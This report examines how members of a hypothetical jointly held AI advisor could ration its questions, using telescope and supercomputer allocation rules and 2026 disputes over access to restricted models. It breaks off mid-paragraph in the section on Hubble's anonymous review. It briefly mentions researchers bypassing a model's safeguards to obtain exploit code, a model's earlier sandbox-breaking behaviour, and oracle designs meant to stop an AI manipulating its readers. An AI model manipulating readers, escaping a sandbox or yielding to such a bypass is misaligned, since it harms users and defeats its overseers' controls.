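# Allocating questions to a shared AI advisor: lessons from telescope and supercomputer time

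## Shared instruments and a shared AI advisor

A large telescope has a fixed number of observing hours in a year, and astronomers ask for far more. Most observatories use a time allocation committee of experts to judge the requests. The observatory announces a round and a deadline, and astronomers send in written requests that explain what they want to observe, why it matters and how long it will take. The committee ranks the requests and recommends which to grant. The observatory's director, who normally has the last word, then grants time from the top of the list until the hours run out. Public supercomputing centres ration processor time in much the same way.

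Oversubscription, the amount requested divided by the amount available, is the usual measure of how hard the committee's job is. It was about nine for the James Webb Space Telescope's fourth yearly round, which closed in October 2024. At that ratio a committee has to reject many good proposals along with the bad ones, and a second Webb can't be built in time to add capacity for the next year.

A group of states could face the same problem if they jointly held an AI that answered questions better than any human expert, but could not all ask it everything they wanted. In this report, such a system is called a shared advisor, and the states or bodies that pay for it are its members. Nobody has built one, so the evidence on rationing comes from telescopes, computing centres and research funders, and any conclusions about rationing questions are inferred from it.

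### An AI that only answers questions

Writers on AI risk call this kind of system an oracle. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, defines an oracle AI as an AI that does nothing in the world except answer questions. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes oracles from genies, which carry out a command and then wait for the next one, and sovereigns, which pursue broad, long-range aims without waiting for commands. An oracle might take any question in ordinary language, or only questions in one field. The most limited kind might answer only yes or no.

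The restriction is a safety measure. A system that can only answer questions has fewer ways to do harm than one that can move money or run machinery, though its answers could still manipulate readers. Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed two designs to address this danger in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). A low-bandwidth oracle picks its answer from a short list that people wrote beforehand. A choice among $n$ options carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, so an answer from a list of eight carries at most three bits, too few for a persuasive essay. With a counterfactual oracle, nobody sees the answer in some randomly chosen episodes, and an automatic process later scores it against what happened. The system earns reward only in those episodes, so training does not reward it for influencing readers.

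Several states might hold an AI advisor jointly so that no single state controls it. Bostrom points out that an oracle that worked exactly as intended would still give enormous power to whoever operated it. If one state operated it, the others would have to trust that state's restraint. Joint holders could inspect the system, see which kinds of question it takes and have a say in what it refuses. Cost is another reason, since a small state could pay for a share of such a system long before it could build one. Intelsat, the satellite body that states founded in 1964, is a precedent, and at least one proposal would copy its structure for AI. Since June 2026, governments have also had a concrete example of depending on a model in someone else's jurisdiction.

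### Why answers could run short when computing is cheap

Someone has to check a shared advisor's answers, and if the advisor is better than any expert, no expert will be able to confirm its work at a glance. Software security already offers a small example. Claude Mythos is the AI company Anthropic's restricted model for finding and fixing software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), some of the organisations with early access reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. One analyst at the consultancy Booz Allen used the model to review eight production systems in twelve days, which the firm says would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. Checking the results still takes a lot of work. Anthropic expects verification to become the bottleneck and advises IT managers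 to set aside more staff for it, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The 129,000 is the organisations' own count, and Anthropic has not published how severe the flaws were or what share have been repaired.

Software flaws are also an easy case, because a tester can often run the exploit and see whether it works. Advice on whether to abandon a currency peg can't be tested this way, and each answer would presumably take more human hours to check.

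Safety is another reason to ration answers. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, which gives chosen organisations access to Mythos, it held back a wide release because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Claude Fable, the version Anthropic sells widely, runs behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests. As a margin of safety, Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. When they block a request in cybersecurity or biology, an older model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with the previous version, so better engineering can loosen this limit.

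The oracle designs would impose their own limits. A member that could ask unlimited eight-option questions could piece together a long message three bits at a time, so a cap on bits per answer also requires a cap on the number of questions. A counterfactual oracle uses part of its capacity on answers that nobody reads.

Members may also be rivals, and some answers are valuable mainly because a competitor lacks them or won't get them until next month. Members could therefore fight over who goes first even if the advisor had enough computing capacity for everyone. The United States' allies have already had this argument over access to the AI model Mythos. In HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia and Five*, the congresswoman Lori Trahan says that Washington was wrong to withhold the model from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States,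 Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and that Australia should have priority.

The opposing view is that these conditions are temporary, because the price of a given level of ability keeps falling. When OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models in June 2026, it described the mid-range model, Terra, as competitive with the earlier GPT-5.5 at half the cost. If that continues, a question that needs a committee this year will soon cost pennies, and members can simply wait.

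How far this goes depends on what an answer costs besides computing. Let $h$ be the share of the cost that pays for human checking, and let computing become $f$ times cheaper. A fixed budget then buys

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/f}$$

times as many answers as before. However large $f$ gets, this never exceeds $1/h$. If members want twice what is available, free computing clears the queue only when checking makes up no more than half the cost. At Webb's ratio of nine, the threshold is about 11 per cent. The sum is generous to the optimists, too, because it holds demand still while prices collapse and assumes that the money saved can hire more checkers. If qualified checkers are simply few, and all of them are already busy, cheaper computing adds nothing.

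Falling prices would probably end the scarcity for routine questions and for questions whose answers a machine can verify, such as formal proofs. They would help much less with hard judgments, and would do little for members who want a newer advisor than a rival has.

### Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later the US government ordered the company, effective immediately, to cut off every foreign national inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had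 sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The government issued the order in response to a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later tested other models on that exploit and found that all of them, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. Anthropic ran this test in its own defence, but if the result is right, the government withdrew a system worldwide over an ability that was already common. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that this order had not come through a transparent process grounded in technical facts.

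Access to Mythos 5 came back on 26 June for a chosen group of US organisations. Accounts of the group differ. Anthropic described it as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A source quoted by The Indian Express put it at more than 100 companies and institutions, including many Fortune 500 firms, and said that many already belonged to Glasswing. *US allows limited access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026), an AFP story in Khaleej Times, describes a small group of cybersecurity firms. Companies outside the group still needed an export licence. "No one knows how these companies are picked and why everyone else is excluded," John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, told reporters.

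OpenAI faced a milder version of the same treatment. Two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a launch. OpenAI said it complied voluntarily. The administration was to approve customers case by case, but TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) could not determine what made a customer eligible. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

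The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained restricted while Anthropic and the government continued to negotiate over further domestic and foreign partners. In mid-July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating who could use new frontier models, but a White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

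Anthropic has since published criteria for its own programme. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), dated 6 October, opened three tiers of access to applicants, and a help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, lists what each requires. Defense Access, for ordinary security work, is open to individuals and has no default limit on users. Red Team Access, for authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, allows up to 75 users and requires evidence such as testing accreditations or a redacted report. Specialized Access, for tests on systems like power grids, allows up to 25, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. By late November the programme covered Mythos 5.2, the successor released on 9 November, and verified US public sector teams could use it in a government cloud. Foreign firms have also gained access. The Indian company Data Ingenious announced its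 access on 21 November but did not disclose its tier, as The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2 cybersecurity* (2026) noted.

The government's position is still unclear. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted in mid-October that the administration had not released its framework for frontier models, so it was unclear which models the framework covers and whether it bars sharing them with foreign governments. A consortium that hoped to build on an American model would need to know both first. The voluntary accord that six companies signed with the White House in September does not answer these questions. Its milestones, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (3 December 2026), concern board committees, auditors and internal controls.

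All of these arrangements govern who may ask, but not whose question goes first or how the system's capacity is divided among approved users. The closest example of such a rule was commercial. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic let subscribers on most paid plans spend up to half their weekly usage limit on it for a week, after which they had to buy credits to use it. As of December 2026, no government, company or research group appears to have published a scheme for rationing questions to an AI that several states hold jointly.

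### Three tests for a rule

A rule for sharing the advisor should be fair, hard for a strong member to game, and quick enough for urgent questions. Each of these requirements needs a definition, and fairness needs four because people use the word to mean different things.

Equal treatment means no member receives less than another unless it asked for less. Return on contribution means each member receives in proportion to what it pays. Allocation by merit gives capacity to the requests whose answers the judges expect to be most valuable, whoever sends them. Allocation by need gives it first to the members who would suffer most without an answer, for instance because they have no experts of their own.

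A hypothetical consortium shows how much these can differ. Its five members share 1,000 advisor units in a quarter. A unit covers both computing time and the human checking of the answer. The members request 2,000 units, an oversubscription factor of two.

| Member | Pays | Requests | Equal treatment | Return on contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 900 | 212.5 | 520 |
| B | 20% | 400 | 212.5 | 200 |
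| C | 15% | 300 | 212.5 | 150 |
| D | 8% | 150 | 150 | 80 |
| E | 5% | 250 | 212.5 | 50 |

Under equal treatment, D gets everything it asked for and the other four split the rest evenly. The two rules give every member a different amount, and the differences are largest for A and E. Merit and need have no column because they depend on what the questions are. If A's requests were the best, merit could give A all 900 units and leave 100 for everyone else. If E had an epidemic and no virologists, need could give E its full 250, five times what it paid for.

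The disputes over Mythos already mix these meanings. Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, reportedly argued that Indian companies should have access because they maintain code used worldwide, which is an argument from need, or perhaps merit. Trahan's case for Australia rests on how much the United States relies on its allies, which is closer to contribution. Coleman's complaint is more basic, because nobody can judge whether a list is fair in any of the four senses without knowing how the government drew it up.

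The test for gaming starts from a standard idea in economics. A rule is strategy-proof if no member gains by misstating what it wants or thinks. Write $t_i$ for member $i$'s true wishes, $s_i$ for any false report, $r_{-i}$ for whatever the others report, $f$ for the rule and $u_i$ for how much member $i$ values the result. Then the condition is

$$u_i\big(f(t_i, r_{-i})\big) \ge u_i\big(f(s_i, r_{-i})\big)$$

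for every member, every false report and every set of reports from the others.

Many natural rules fail it. Suppose the consortium cut every request by the same fraction. If all the requests were honest, A would get 450 units. If A claimed to need 1,800 instead of 900, it would get about 621, and the other four's combined share would fall from 550 to 379. E could also exaggerate, but doubling its request would gain it only 97 extra units, compared with A's 171. Under the equal-treatment rule in the table, A would gain nothing by inflating its claim.

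Strategy-proofness is not quite enough, however, because a strong member can gain an advantage without making false statements. It can hire people to write better requests, get its own experts onto the committee, or threaten to leave and take 52 per cent of the budget with it. So the test must cover both whether a member can gain by misstatement and whether its size or wealth gets it more than the rule openly grants.

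Urgency is the easiest to define. An urgent request has a date after which the answer is useless, and the rule succeeds if a checked answer arrives before that date. Response time is counted from submission to the end of checking, including review and computing. The rule can be judged by the share of urgent requests answered in time, weighed against what ordinary requests lose, since capacity reserved for emergencies may sit idle.

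A yearly round would be too slow for most urgent questions, and so would much faster procedures. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though it says demand has pushed Red Team reviews past that target. It makes these access decisions once per applicant, whereas a committee that took as long over each question would be too slow to help in a bank run. Anthropic eases the delay by granting applicants any lower tier they qualify for while the longer review continues. A consortium might similarly release a provisional answer before the full check, if its members were willing to act on advice that nobody had yet verified.

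## How to count a question

A rule that gives one member 520 units and another 50 is only as good as the unit. If the first member can pack a month of work into a single unit and the second can't, their shares on paper mean little. The people who run telescopes and supercomputers have had this problem for decades, and they mostly solve it by charging for everything that keeps the machine busy. (To charge here means to deduct from an allocation. No money has to change hands.)

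### Orbits, hours and node-hours

The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which runs the Hubble Space Telescope's science programme, counts observing time in orbits. Hubble circles the Earth every 96 minutes, and the Earth hides most targets for nearly half of each orbit. In the *HST Primer*, its guide for applicants, STScI tells astronomers to lay out all their exposures and overheads and then request whole orbits, so a plan that runs ten minutes into a second orbit counts as two.

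Only part of each orbit goes to the observation. According to STScI's *HST Primer*, most fixed targets are visible for 50 to 54 minutes per orbit, and locking on to guide stars takes 6.5 of those minutes. Taking one spectrum with the STIS instrument requires another 6 minutes to centre the target and 5 for instrument overhead. That can leave 32.5 minutes of exposure out of the 96 counted against the allocation. A second consecutive orbit on the same target generally doesn't need the centring step, so one long visit has less overhead than several short ones.

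ALMA, an array of 66 radio antennas in Chile, counts observing time in hours, including calibration and other overheads (Stoehr, Díaz Trigo and colleagues, *ALMA Publication Statistics*, 2026). Its antennas form three arrays that can work at the same time, and the observatory counts the hours on each separately. The Joint ALMA Observatory's *Cycle 13 Proposal Submission Statistics* (2026) reports that astronomers requested 37,474 hours on the main array of 12-metre dishes, 8.7 times the 4,300 available, and 15,852 hours on the array of 7-metre dishes.

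For their statistics, Stoehr and colleagues convert hours by dish area, so an hour on the 7-metre array counts as about 0.077 of an hour on the main one, and the 15,852 hours become roughly 1,220. That works for counting papers per hour, but dish area is unrelated to which array has the longer queue. Anyone who combines computing and human checking into one unit also has to choose a conversion rate, and could choose one that ignores which of the two has the longer queue.

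Computing centres usually count usage in node-hours. A node is one of the separate computers that make up a supercomputer, so a job that runs on 100 nodes for three hours uses 300 node-hours. Where a centre allocates whole nodes, it counts the full node even if a job leaves half the processors idle. On machines that do most of their work on graphics processors, the unit is often the GPU-hour.

The consortium also needs to decide who is charged for mistakes. Under ALMA's user policies, if an astronomer supplies the wrong coordinates, the observatory charges the astronomer's region as if the observation had worked and doesn't repeat it. If ALMA's staff or software cause the error, the astronomer isn't charged. The equivalent for an advisor would be to charge a badly worded question to the member who asked it and a botched check to the consortium.

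Applicants state how much telescope time they need, so someone has to check the figures. At Hubble, STScI's instrument scientists settle technical issues. Reviewers judge whether the case justifies the orbits requested, but STScI's *Hubble Space Telescope Call for Proposals for Cycle 34* (2025) tells them to accept or reject a request as it stands, without trimming it. This removes one reason to pad requests, since applicants who expect a cut will ask for more. ALMA builds most of its technical limits into the software that astronomers use to write their requests. The observatory can still declare an observation infeasible later, and its head of science operations makes the final decision on the advice of a small standing committee.

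These checks work because the physics is known. An astronomer enters a target's brightness into a public calculator and gets an exposure time, and an instrument scientist can repeat the calculation. No such calculator exists for a question about a currency peg. A short trial run might give a fair estimate of the computing needed, but the hours of checking would be harder to estimate. The consortium would probably need a year or two of records before its estimates were any good.

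### Four possible units

The simplest unit is the question itself, with each member getting a fixed number of questions a year. Hubble does something similar for snapshots, which are short observations that fill gaps in the schedule. Applicants request a number of targets instead of a number of orbits. This works because every snapshot must take less than one orbit, overheads included. Questions have no natural size limit, so a member who gets ten a year will make each one as large as possible.

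Suppose a finance ministry wants to know whether each of ten banks would survive a sharp rise in interest rates. It could ask ten yes-or-no questions, or one question about all ten banks. Say the advisor needs 1 machine-hour to process the background material and 2 more for each bank, while the human checkers need 1 hour to read it and 4 more for each bank. If the ministry asks about each bank separately, the advisor and the checkers repeat the background work every time.

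| Unit | Ten questions | One bundled question | Saving from bundling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| Computing, machine-hours | 30 | 21 | 30% |
| Human checking, hours | 50 | 41 | 18% |
| Information released, bits | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Counting questions fails badly here, because the ministry gets ten answers but uses only one question of its allocation, which leaves less for members who ask single questions. If the consortium counts computing or checking hours instead, bundling still saves the ministry some hours, but it saves the consortium the same number, because nobody does the background work twice. There is no reason to stop that kind of bundling. STScI encourages it at Hubble, where some programmes that return to a target within six weeks can reuse the original centring.

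Information is the only unit in the table whose count doesn't change when questions are bundled. It comes from Armstrong's low-bandwidth oracle, which can convey at most $\log_2 n$ bits by choosing among $n$ answers. Ten yes-or-no answers have $2^{10}$ possible combinations, so they carry at most 10 bits whether the ministry asks for them separately or together. Counting bits also helps identify bundles phrased as a single question. "Rank these ten banks from safest to weakest" sounds like one question, but ten banks have 3,628,800 possible orders, so the answer can carry almost 22 bits, more than twice as much as the ten separate verdicts. A refusal also counts as an output, so an oracle that can choose from eight answers or decline has nine possible outputs, and its limit rises from 3 bits to about 3.2.

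However, bits are a very poor measure of how much to charge against an asker's allocation. Whether to abandon a currency peg is a one-bit question, but the answer might take hundreds of hours to check. A 500-word summary of a public document can carry up to 5,000 bits, even with a vocabulary of only 1,024 words, and a junior official could check it in a morning. A consortium could still cap bits for safety, as Armstrong intended, and use some other measure to charge for questions.

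That leaves computing and checking, and neither is enough by itself. Computing is easy to meter, but a member charged only for computing has no reason to limit the checkers' work, even though their time may well be the scarcer resource. If the consortium charged only for checking, members could request enormous calculations whose results take a minute to verify. STScI has a similar problem with Hubble. Some requests, including those for work on old data, use no main observing orbits but do use other resources. STScI therefore ranks them with all the other requests and approves only those above the cut-off.

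Whatever unit is used for counting, a member can still attach nine weak questions to a strong one in the hope that reviewers will approve all ten. Members can also gain by splitting a request, for example where each part gets its own lottery ticket.

### Follow-up questions

A useful answer often leads to another question, and nobody knows at the start how long the exchange will last. If each answer costs $c$ and leads to a follow-up with probability $p$, the expected cost of the whole exchange is

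$$\frac{c}{1-p}.$$

At $p = 0.5$ that is twice what the first answer uses, and at $p = 0.8$ it is five times as much. A member who books only enough capacity for the first answer will routinely overrun. If everyone books for the worst case, a lot of capacity will sit idle.

ALMA's rule for overruns would transfer fairly well to a shared advisor. When a set of observations has taken more than twice its estimated time and still misses its target quality, regional staff report how much more time it needs and whether that time would be useful. A manager then either returns the observations to the queue or gives the astronomer whatever data exist. If a consortium counted each exchange at its expected length and reviewed any that ran past twice that length, it would review about 6 per cent of exchanges at $p = 0.5$ and about 11 per cent at $p = 0.8$. That seems a tolerable load, provided members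 estimate $p$ honestly.

The consortium would also have to decide what counts as a follow-up, or members would use one approved question to ask others. ALMA faces a similar problem when astronomers want to change an approved project. Its staff can make a minor change without a formal request if it doesn't alter the scientific scope or add observing time. A major change requires approval, which ALMA gives only if the change is essential to the project's original goals. Astronomers can't use the procedure to expand those goals. On this model, asking the advisor to explain a step in its reasoning would be a minor change, while asking it to repeat the bank analysis for another country would be a new request.

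Some follow-ups are predictable, such as a quarterly update to a forecast. Hubble applicants can request observations over as many as three yearly cycles, or five for long-term monitoring. STScI's *HST Proposal Categories* classifies such a request by its total orbits across all the years, so an applicant can't make a large project look small by splitting it across years.

### When someone has already paid for the answer

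An hour of telescope time is gone once someone has used it, but the consortium could easily copy an answer to all its members. If a second member asks the same question, the easiest response is to hand over the first member's answer. But the first member may have wanted the answer mainly because its rivals didn't have it. Astronomers face a milder form of this conflict, since their data are also easy to copy and they also like to be first. Observatories manage it by forbidding needless repeat observations, giving each team a period of exclusive access to its data, and then opening the archive.

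STScI counts a Hubble observation as a duplicate if it covers the same target with the same instrument, in a similar mode, and with similar spectral range, resolution, and exposure or sensitivity. Applicants must search the catalogue, declare any duplicates and show that their scientific aims are significantly different. If genuine duplicates turn up later, STScI cuts the programme's orbits. ALMA's rule is much the same. When two teams request the same observation in the same round, the higher-ranked team usually gets it, although ALMA may weigh regional shares if the ranks are close. The losing team can't see the data until the winner's exclusive period ends.

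That period varies. For Hubble programmes of fewer than 75 orbits, it is normally six months from the day the data enter the archive. Larger programmes get none by default, which gives a team that needs 76 orbits some reason to try to manage with 74. The James Webb Space Telescope, which STScI also operates, has usually given observers twelve months and has its own restrictions on duplicates. ALMA gives twelve months from when it tells the team that checked data are ready. If the team asks for raw data sooner, the twelve months start sooner. The same rule would be sensible for a member that takes a provisional answer before the checkers have finished.

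Observatories disagree on whether to shorten or lengthen these periods of exclusive access. ALMA used to allow six months for observations made in the director's discretionary time, but in 2025 it cut that to zero except in special cases. The US National Radio Astronomy Observatory has increased the period on its own telescopes from one year to two, according to *What's New in 26B?*. Observatories also differ on whether applicants can benefit from waiving the period. For snapshots, STScI tells reviewers to favour teams that waive some or all of their exclusive access, whereas ALMA doesn't let applicants waive theirs in a proposal. A consortium that wanted open answers could follow STScI and reward them, by deducting less from a team's allocation.

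None of these periods lasts until a team publishes. ALMA teams take a median of 2.1 years to publish their first paper after receiving their data, according to Stoehr and colleagues, so the data have typically been public for more than a year by then. A head start is evidently enough for astronomers, but a state that asks how to negotiate with a neighbour needs the answer to stay secret until the talks end, and possibly long after.

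Even so, ALMA's archive is heavily reused. In 2024, 39 per cent of papers based on ALMA data used at least some archival data, and about half of those used only archival data. This count is conservative because Stoehr and colleagues treat data as archival only if no member of the original team co-wrote the paper. Of the projects that have led to at least one paper, 60 per cent have contributed to more than one, and 14 per cent have led only to papers by people outside the original team.

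Archives also help people who get little telescope time. Stoehr and colleagues found that authors in countries with incomes below about $15,000 a head, such as India, Vietnam and Brazil, rely especially heavily on archival data, while authors in ALMA's member states mostly use data their own teams requested. An open archive of answers might also help a member like E, which pays 5 per cent, by letting it read the answers funded by the other members.

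### A register of past answers

These figures don't measure how many observing requests the archive prevented. Many archival papers use old data to answer new questions, and many combine old data with new. For an advisor, the saving would depend on how often and how soon members repeat one another's questions.

Take total demand $D$, and let a share $r$ of it consist of questions that the advisor has already answered for someone else. Suppose each asker gets exclusive access for a time $T$, repeats arrive after an average delay of $m$ with exponentially falling frequency, and the advisor works afresh on any repeat that arrives during the exclusive period. The demand that remains is

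$$D\left(1 - r\,e^{-T/m}\right).$$

With 2,000 units of demand and $r = 0.3$, a fully open register cuts demand to 1,400. If repeats arrive after three months on average, one month of exclusivity raises demand to about 1,570. Hubble's six months raises it to 1,919, which removes most of the saving, and ALMA's twelve months removes almost all of it. For slow subjects like sea walls or pensions, where repeats might take two years on average, six months of exclusivity removes only about a fifth of the saving. A single period for every kind of question would therefore be a poor choice. Secrecy would waste the most capacity on questions about a crisis that all members face in the same week, which are also the questions they most want to hide.

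The sum leaves out answers that go stale, which reduce the saving, and new questions that members think of while reading old answers, which add to demand.

Running the register would also disclose information. ALMA publishes the target positions, frequencies and integration times of its top-grade projects, including those still waiting for observation, so that applicants can avoid duplicates. It never publishes the scientific justification, and it keeps the details of rejected requests confidential. Some applicants might prefer to hide their targets, and ALMA warns that deliberately entering false coordinates may bring sanctions. Astronomers can accept this because a position on the sky reveals only part of an idea. States often need to keep the topic itself secret, because rivals who learn that a finance ministry has asked about a particular bank know which bank worries it.

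Keeping the register closed doesn't fully hide which questions members have asked. If the consortium refused a repeated question as a duplicate, the second member would know that someone had asked it before, and a curious member could submit questions just to see which ones were refused.

Silent reuse might work better. When a second member asks the same question, staff deduct the full amount from its allocation, return the stored answer after the usual delay and put the saved capacity back into the pool. The first member loses little, because the second would have used its allocation to get an answer anyway. But members would have to trust the staff with everyone's questions, and the method would fail for any answer that drew on the first member's private data. Members would also need to agree to it in advance, because staff would be deducting capacity for work that nobody did, without telling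 the second member.

If the first member to ask a question could block all repeats, members could reserve topics. ALMA has a small version of this problem. Europe's share now includes guaranteed time for teams that help develop the observatory, and their projects can stay in the queue for five years. Sagawa (2026), in *ASAC March 2026 Report*, relays a complaint from the East Asian advisory committee that other astronomers can't tell whether those targets are off limits in the meantime. A consortium could avoid this uncertainty by letting any claim on a question lapse after a few weeks unless work had begun.

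### The advisor unit and the five members

The advisor unit is a made-up measure for this arithmetic, and no observatory or AI company uses it. One unit equals an hour of qualified checking or ten machine-hours of computing. The ministry's ten separate questions about banks therefore take 53 units, and the bundled question takes 43.1. The cap on bits is separate from the unit.

A single number can hide a shortage of one resource. Suppose the 1,000 units available in a quarter consist of 900 hours of checking and 1,000 machine-hours. Requests that need 950 hours of checking and 500 machine-hours also add up to 1,000 units, but the consortium would be 50 checking hours short. A real consortium would have to adjust its conversion rate or keep two accounts, as ALMA does with its arrays. The worked examples assume that members need the two resources in the same proportion as the supply, so one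 number is enough.

Members A to E are invented as well, with payments and requests that make different rules give clearly different results.

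## Expert panels at Hubble, Webb and public computing centres

Once a request has been sized, someone must decide whether to grant it. Hubble's committee is easy to follow because STScI publishes its instructions to reviewers. *Hubble Cycle 34 Call for Proposals* (Jones, 2025) announced the opening of Cycle 34, the 2026 round, on 12 December 2025. The round closed on 16 April 2026.

Astronomers submitted 884 requests by the deadline. Of these, 780 sought observing time, for a total of 20,487 orbits, according to *HST Cycle 34* (Hamanowicz, 2026). Most of the others were for snapshots or for research on existing data. STScI expected to allocate up to 2,700 orbits, so observers requested about 7.6 times the number available.

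### Preliminary grades and the first cut

STScI first sorts requests by subject and size. Its *HST Proposal Selection Procedures* lists eight subject panels, from the solar system to supermassive black holes. In four of these subjects, the smallest observing requests (15 orbits or fewer) mostly go to external reviewers, who never meet. Five reviewers grade each request, and STScI averages their grades and marks the top-ranked requests as recommended. *HST Cycle 34 External Panelist Orientation* (Peeples, 2026) adds that applicants receive these reviewers' comments word for word.

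Requests for 16 to 74 orbits go to a discussion panel. Four or five of its members read each one and give it three grades from 1 (best) to 5. The first is for impact within the request's own specialty, the second for impact on the rest of astronomy, and the third for suitability, meaning whether the project is feasible and really needs Hubble. All three have equal weight. If $k$ reviewers give grades $a_j$, $b_j$ and $c_j$, the average is

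$$g = \frac{1}{3k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(a_j + b_j + c_j).$$

If one of five reviewers changes all three grades from 3 to 1, the average improves by 0.4. That could be enough to get a borderline request approved, so a member with a friend on the panel would have an advantage.

STScI drops the lower-ranked requests before the panel meets. It hides the preliminary grades of the remaining requests from the panel so that they don't bias the start of the discussion. Each panelist may ask to bring back one rejected request, but Peeples (2026), in *HST Cycle 34 Discussion Panelist Orientation*, warns that such requests very rarely win time. In the 2025 round, this first cut removed 28 of the 98 requests for medium-sized programmes, according to STScI's *HST Cycle 33* (2025). Four or five people, each reading alone, effectively decided each of those 28 requests.

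### From the panel to the director

The discussion panels met by video for four days in late June. Before each request came up, anyone with a conflict of interest left the meeting. One reviewer summarised the request, a second added comments, and the panel discussed it without comparing it to any other. Then everyone present had to grade it again, except the chair and vice-chair, who only ran the meeting.

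Staff turn the new grades into a ranked list. A panel can change the order by comparing requests two at a time, for instance to balance the topics better. Peeples notes that panels vary from making no changes to making many.

Each panel has a pool of $N$ orbits and recommends requests from the top of its list until the pool runs out, at what STScI calls the 1N line. The panel must rank enough requests to fill at least $2N$ orbits, which presumably gives the director some substitutes. It learns who wrote the requests above the line only after it has frozen the ranking. If a team seems to lack the necessary expertise, the panel can tell the director but can no longer move the request down.

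Requests for 75 orbits or more go to an executive committee of the overall chair, the eight panel chairs and seven vice-chairs. The subject panels send it comments through their chairs. STScI warns applicants that few members will know the broad subject of a given request, and perhaps none will know the specialty. The committee also looks at the balance of the whole programme. STScI's director then makes the final decision.

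In the 2025 round, STScI disqualified 33 of 833 submissions before review, 20 of them for exceeding page limits and five for breaking the anonymity rules. It approved 151 of the remaining 800, or 19 per cent. These received 2,731 of the 17,647 orbits requested, or 15 per cent.

Astronomers from the European Space Agency's side of the partnership led 20.6 per cent of the requests that reviewers considered and 21.2 per cent of those approved. They received 19.4 per cent of the orbits. Reviewers who couldn't see names therefore approved European requests at about the same rate as the others. If a consortium's panel did the same, and the members' questions were equally good, each member would get half of what it requested. E would get two and a half times what its contribution would buy. A would get 70 units less than it paid for, and might reasonably ask why it should pay 52 per cent of the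 bill.

### How Hubble divides its orbits

STScI keeps separate pools of telescope time for requests of different sizes. Without them, large projects would struggle, because a panel could please five teams by giving each ten orbits instead of giving one team 50. In Cycle 34, the pools compared with demand as follows.

| Orbits per request | Requests | Orbits requested | Orbits on offer | Oversubscription |
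|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–34 | 619 | 9,104 | 1,350 | 6.7 |
| 35–74 | 120 | 6,281 | 675 | 9.3 |
| 75 or more | 41 | 5,102 | 675 | 7.6 |

STScI aims for similar success rates across sizes, but it announces the pools before it knows what astronomers will request. In the 2025 round, 12 per cent of medium requests succeeded, against 20 per cent of all other observing requests. A team that needs 36 orbits therefore has a reason to make do with 34.

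STScI divides the small and medium pools among panels in proportion to demand. If the requests sent to panel $p$ add up to $R_p$ orbits, its share of a pool of $T$ orbits is

$$N_p = T\,\frac{R_p}{\sum_q R_q}.$$

This gives every panel the same oversubscription, so a request isn't at a disadvantage because its subject is popular, and nobody has to decide whether planets matter more than galaxies. But astronomers in one subject can get more orbits for it by requesting more. The same proportional rule would let A gain 171 units by doubling its claim. An astronomer has little reason to pad a request, because the extra orbits are shared with everyone else in the subject, but a state that asked most of the consortium's finance questions would keep most of the gain. The consortium could fix each subject's pool before requests arrive, though members would then argue over the pools.

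Each panel ranks medium requests in the same list as small ones. Medium requests above the 1N line use a separate medium pool until it runs out, and then the panel's small pool. Suppose a panel has 100 small orbits and 70 medium orbits, and three medium requests above the line need 40, 30 and 50 orbits. The first two use up the medium pool. If the panel also wants the third, it has to give up half its small orbits.

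Any orbits set aside for medium requests that a panel doesn't use return to a common pool, and the panel can't use them for small requests. It therefore gains nothing by rejecting a good medium request to make room for several small ones. The consortium could use the same rule to keep many quick questions from displacing long studies.

### Hiding the applicants' names

Hubble has used dual-anonymous review since 2018. The change followed *Gender-Correlated Systematics in HST Proposal Selection* (2014), in which Neill Reid, an astronomer at STScI, compared the success rates of men and women over about a decade of yearly rounds. Requests led by men did better every year. The gap in any single year could have been chance, but if men and women had equal odds, men would come out ahead ten years in a row only about once in a thousand tries. The gap was smaller among researchers who had earned doctorates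 since 2000.

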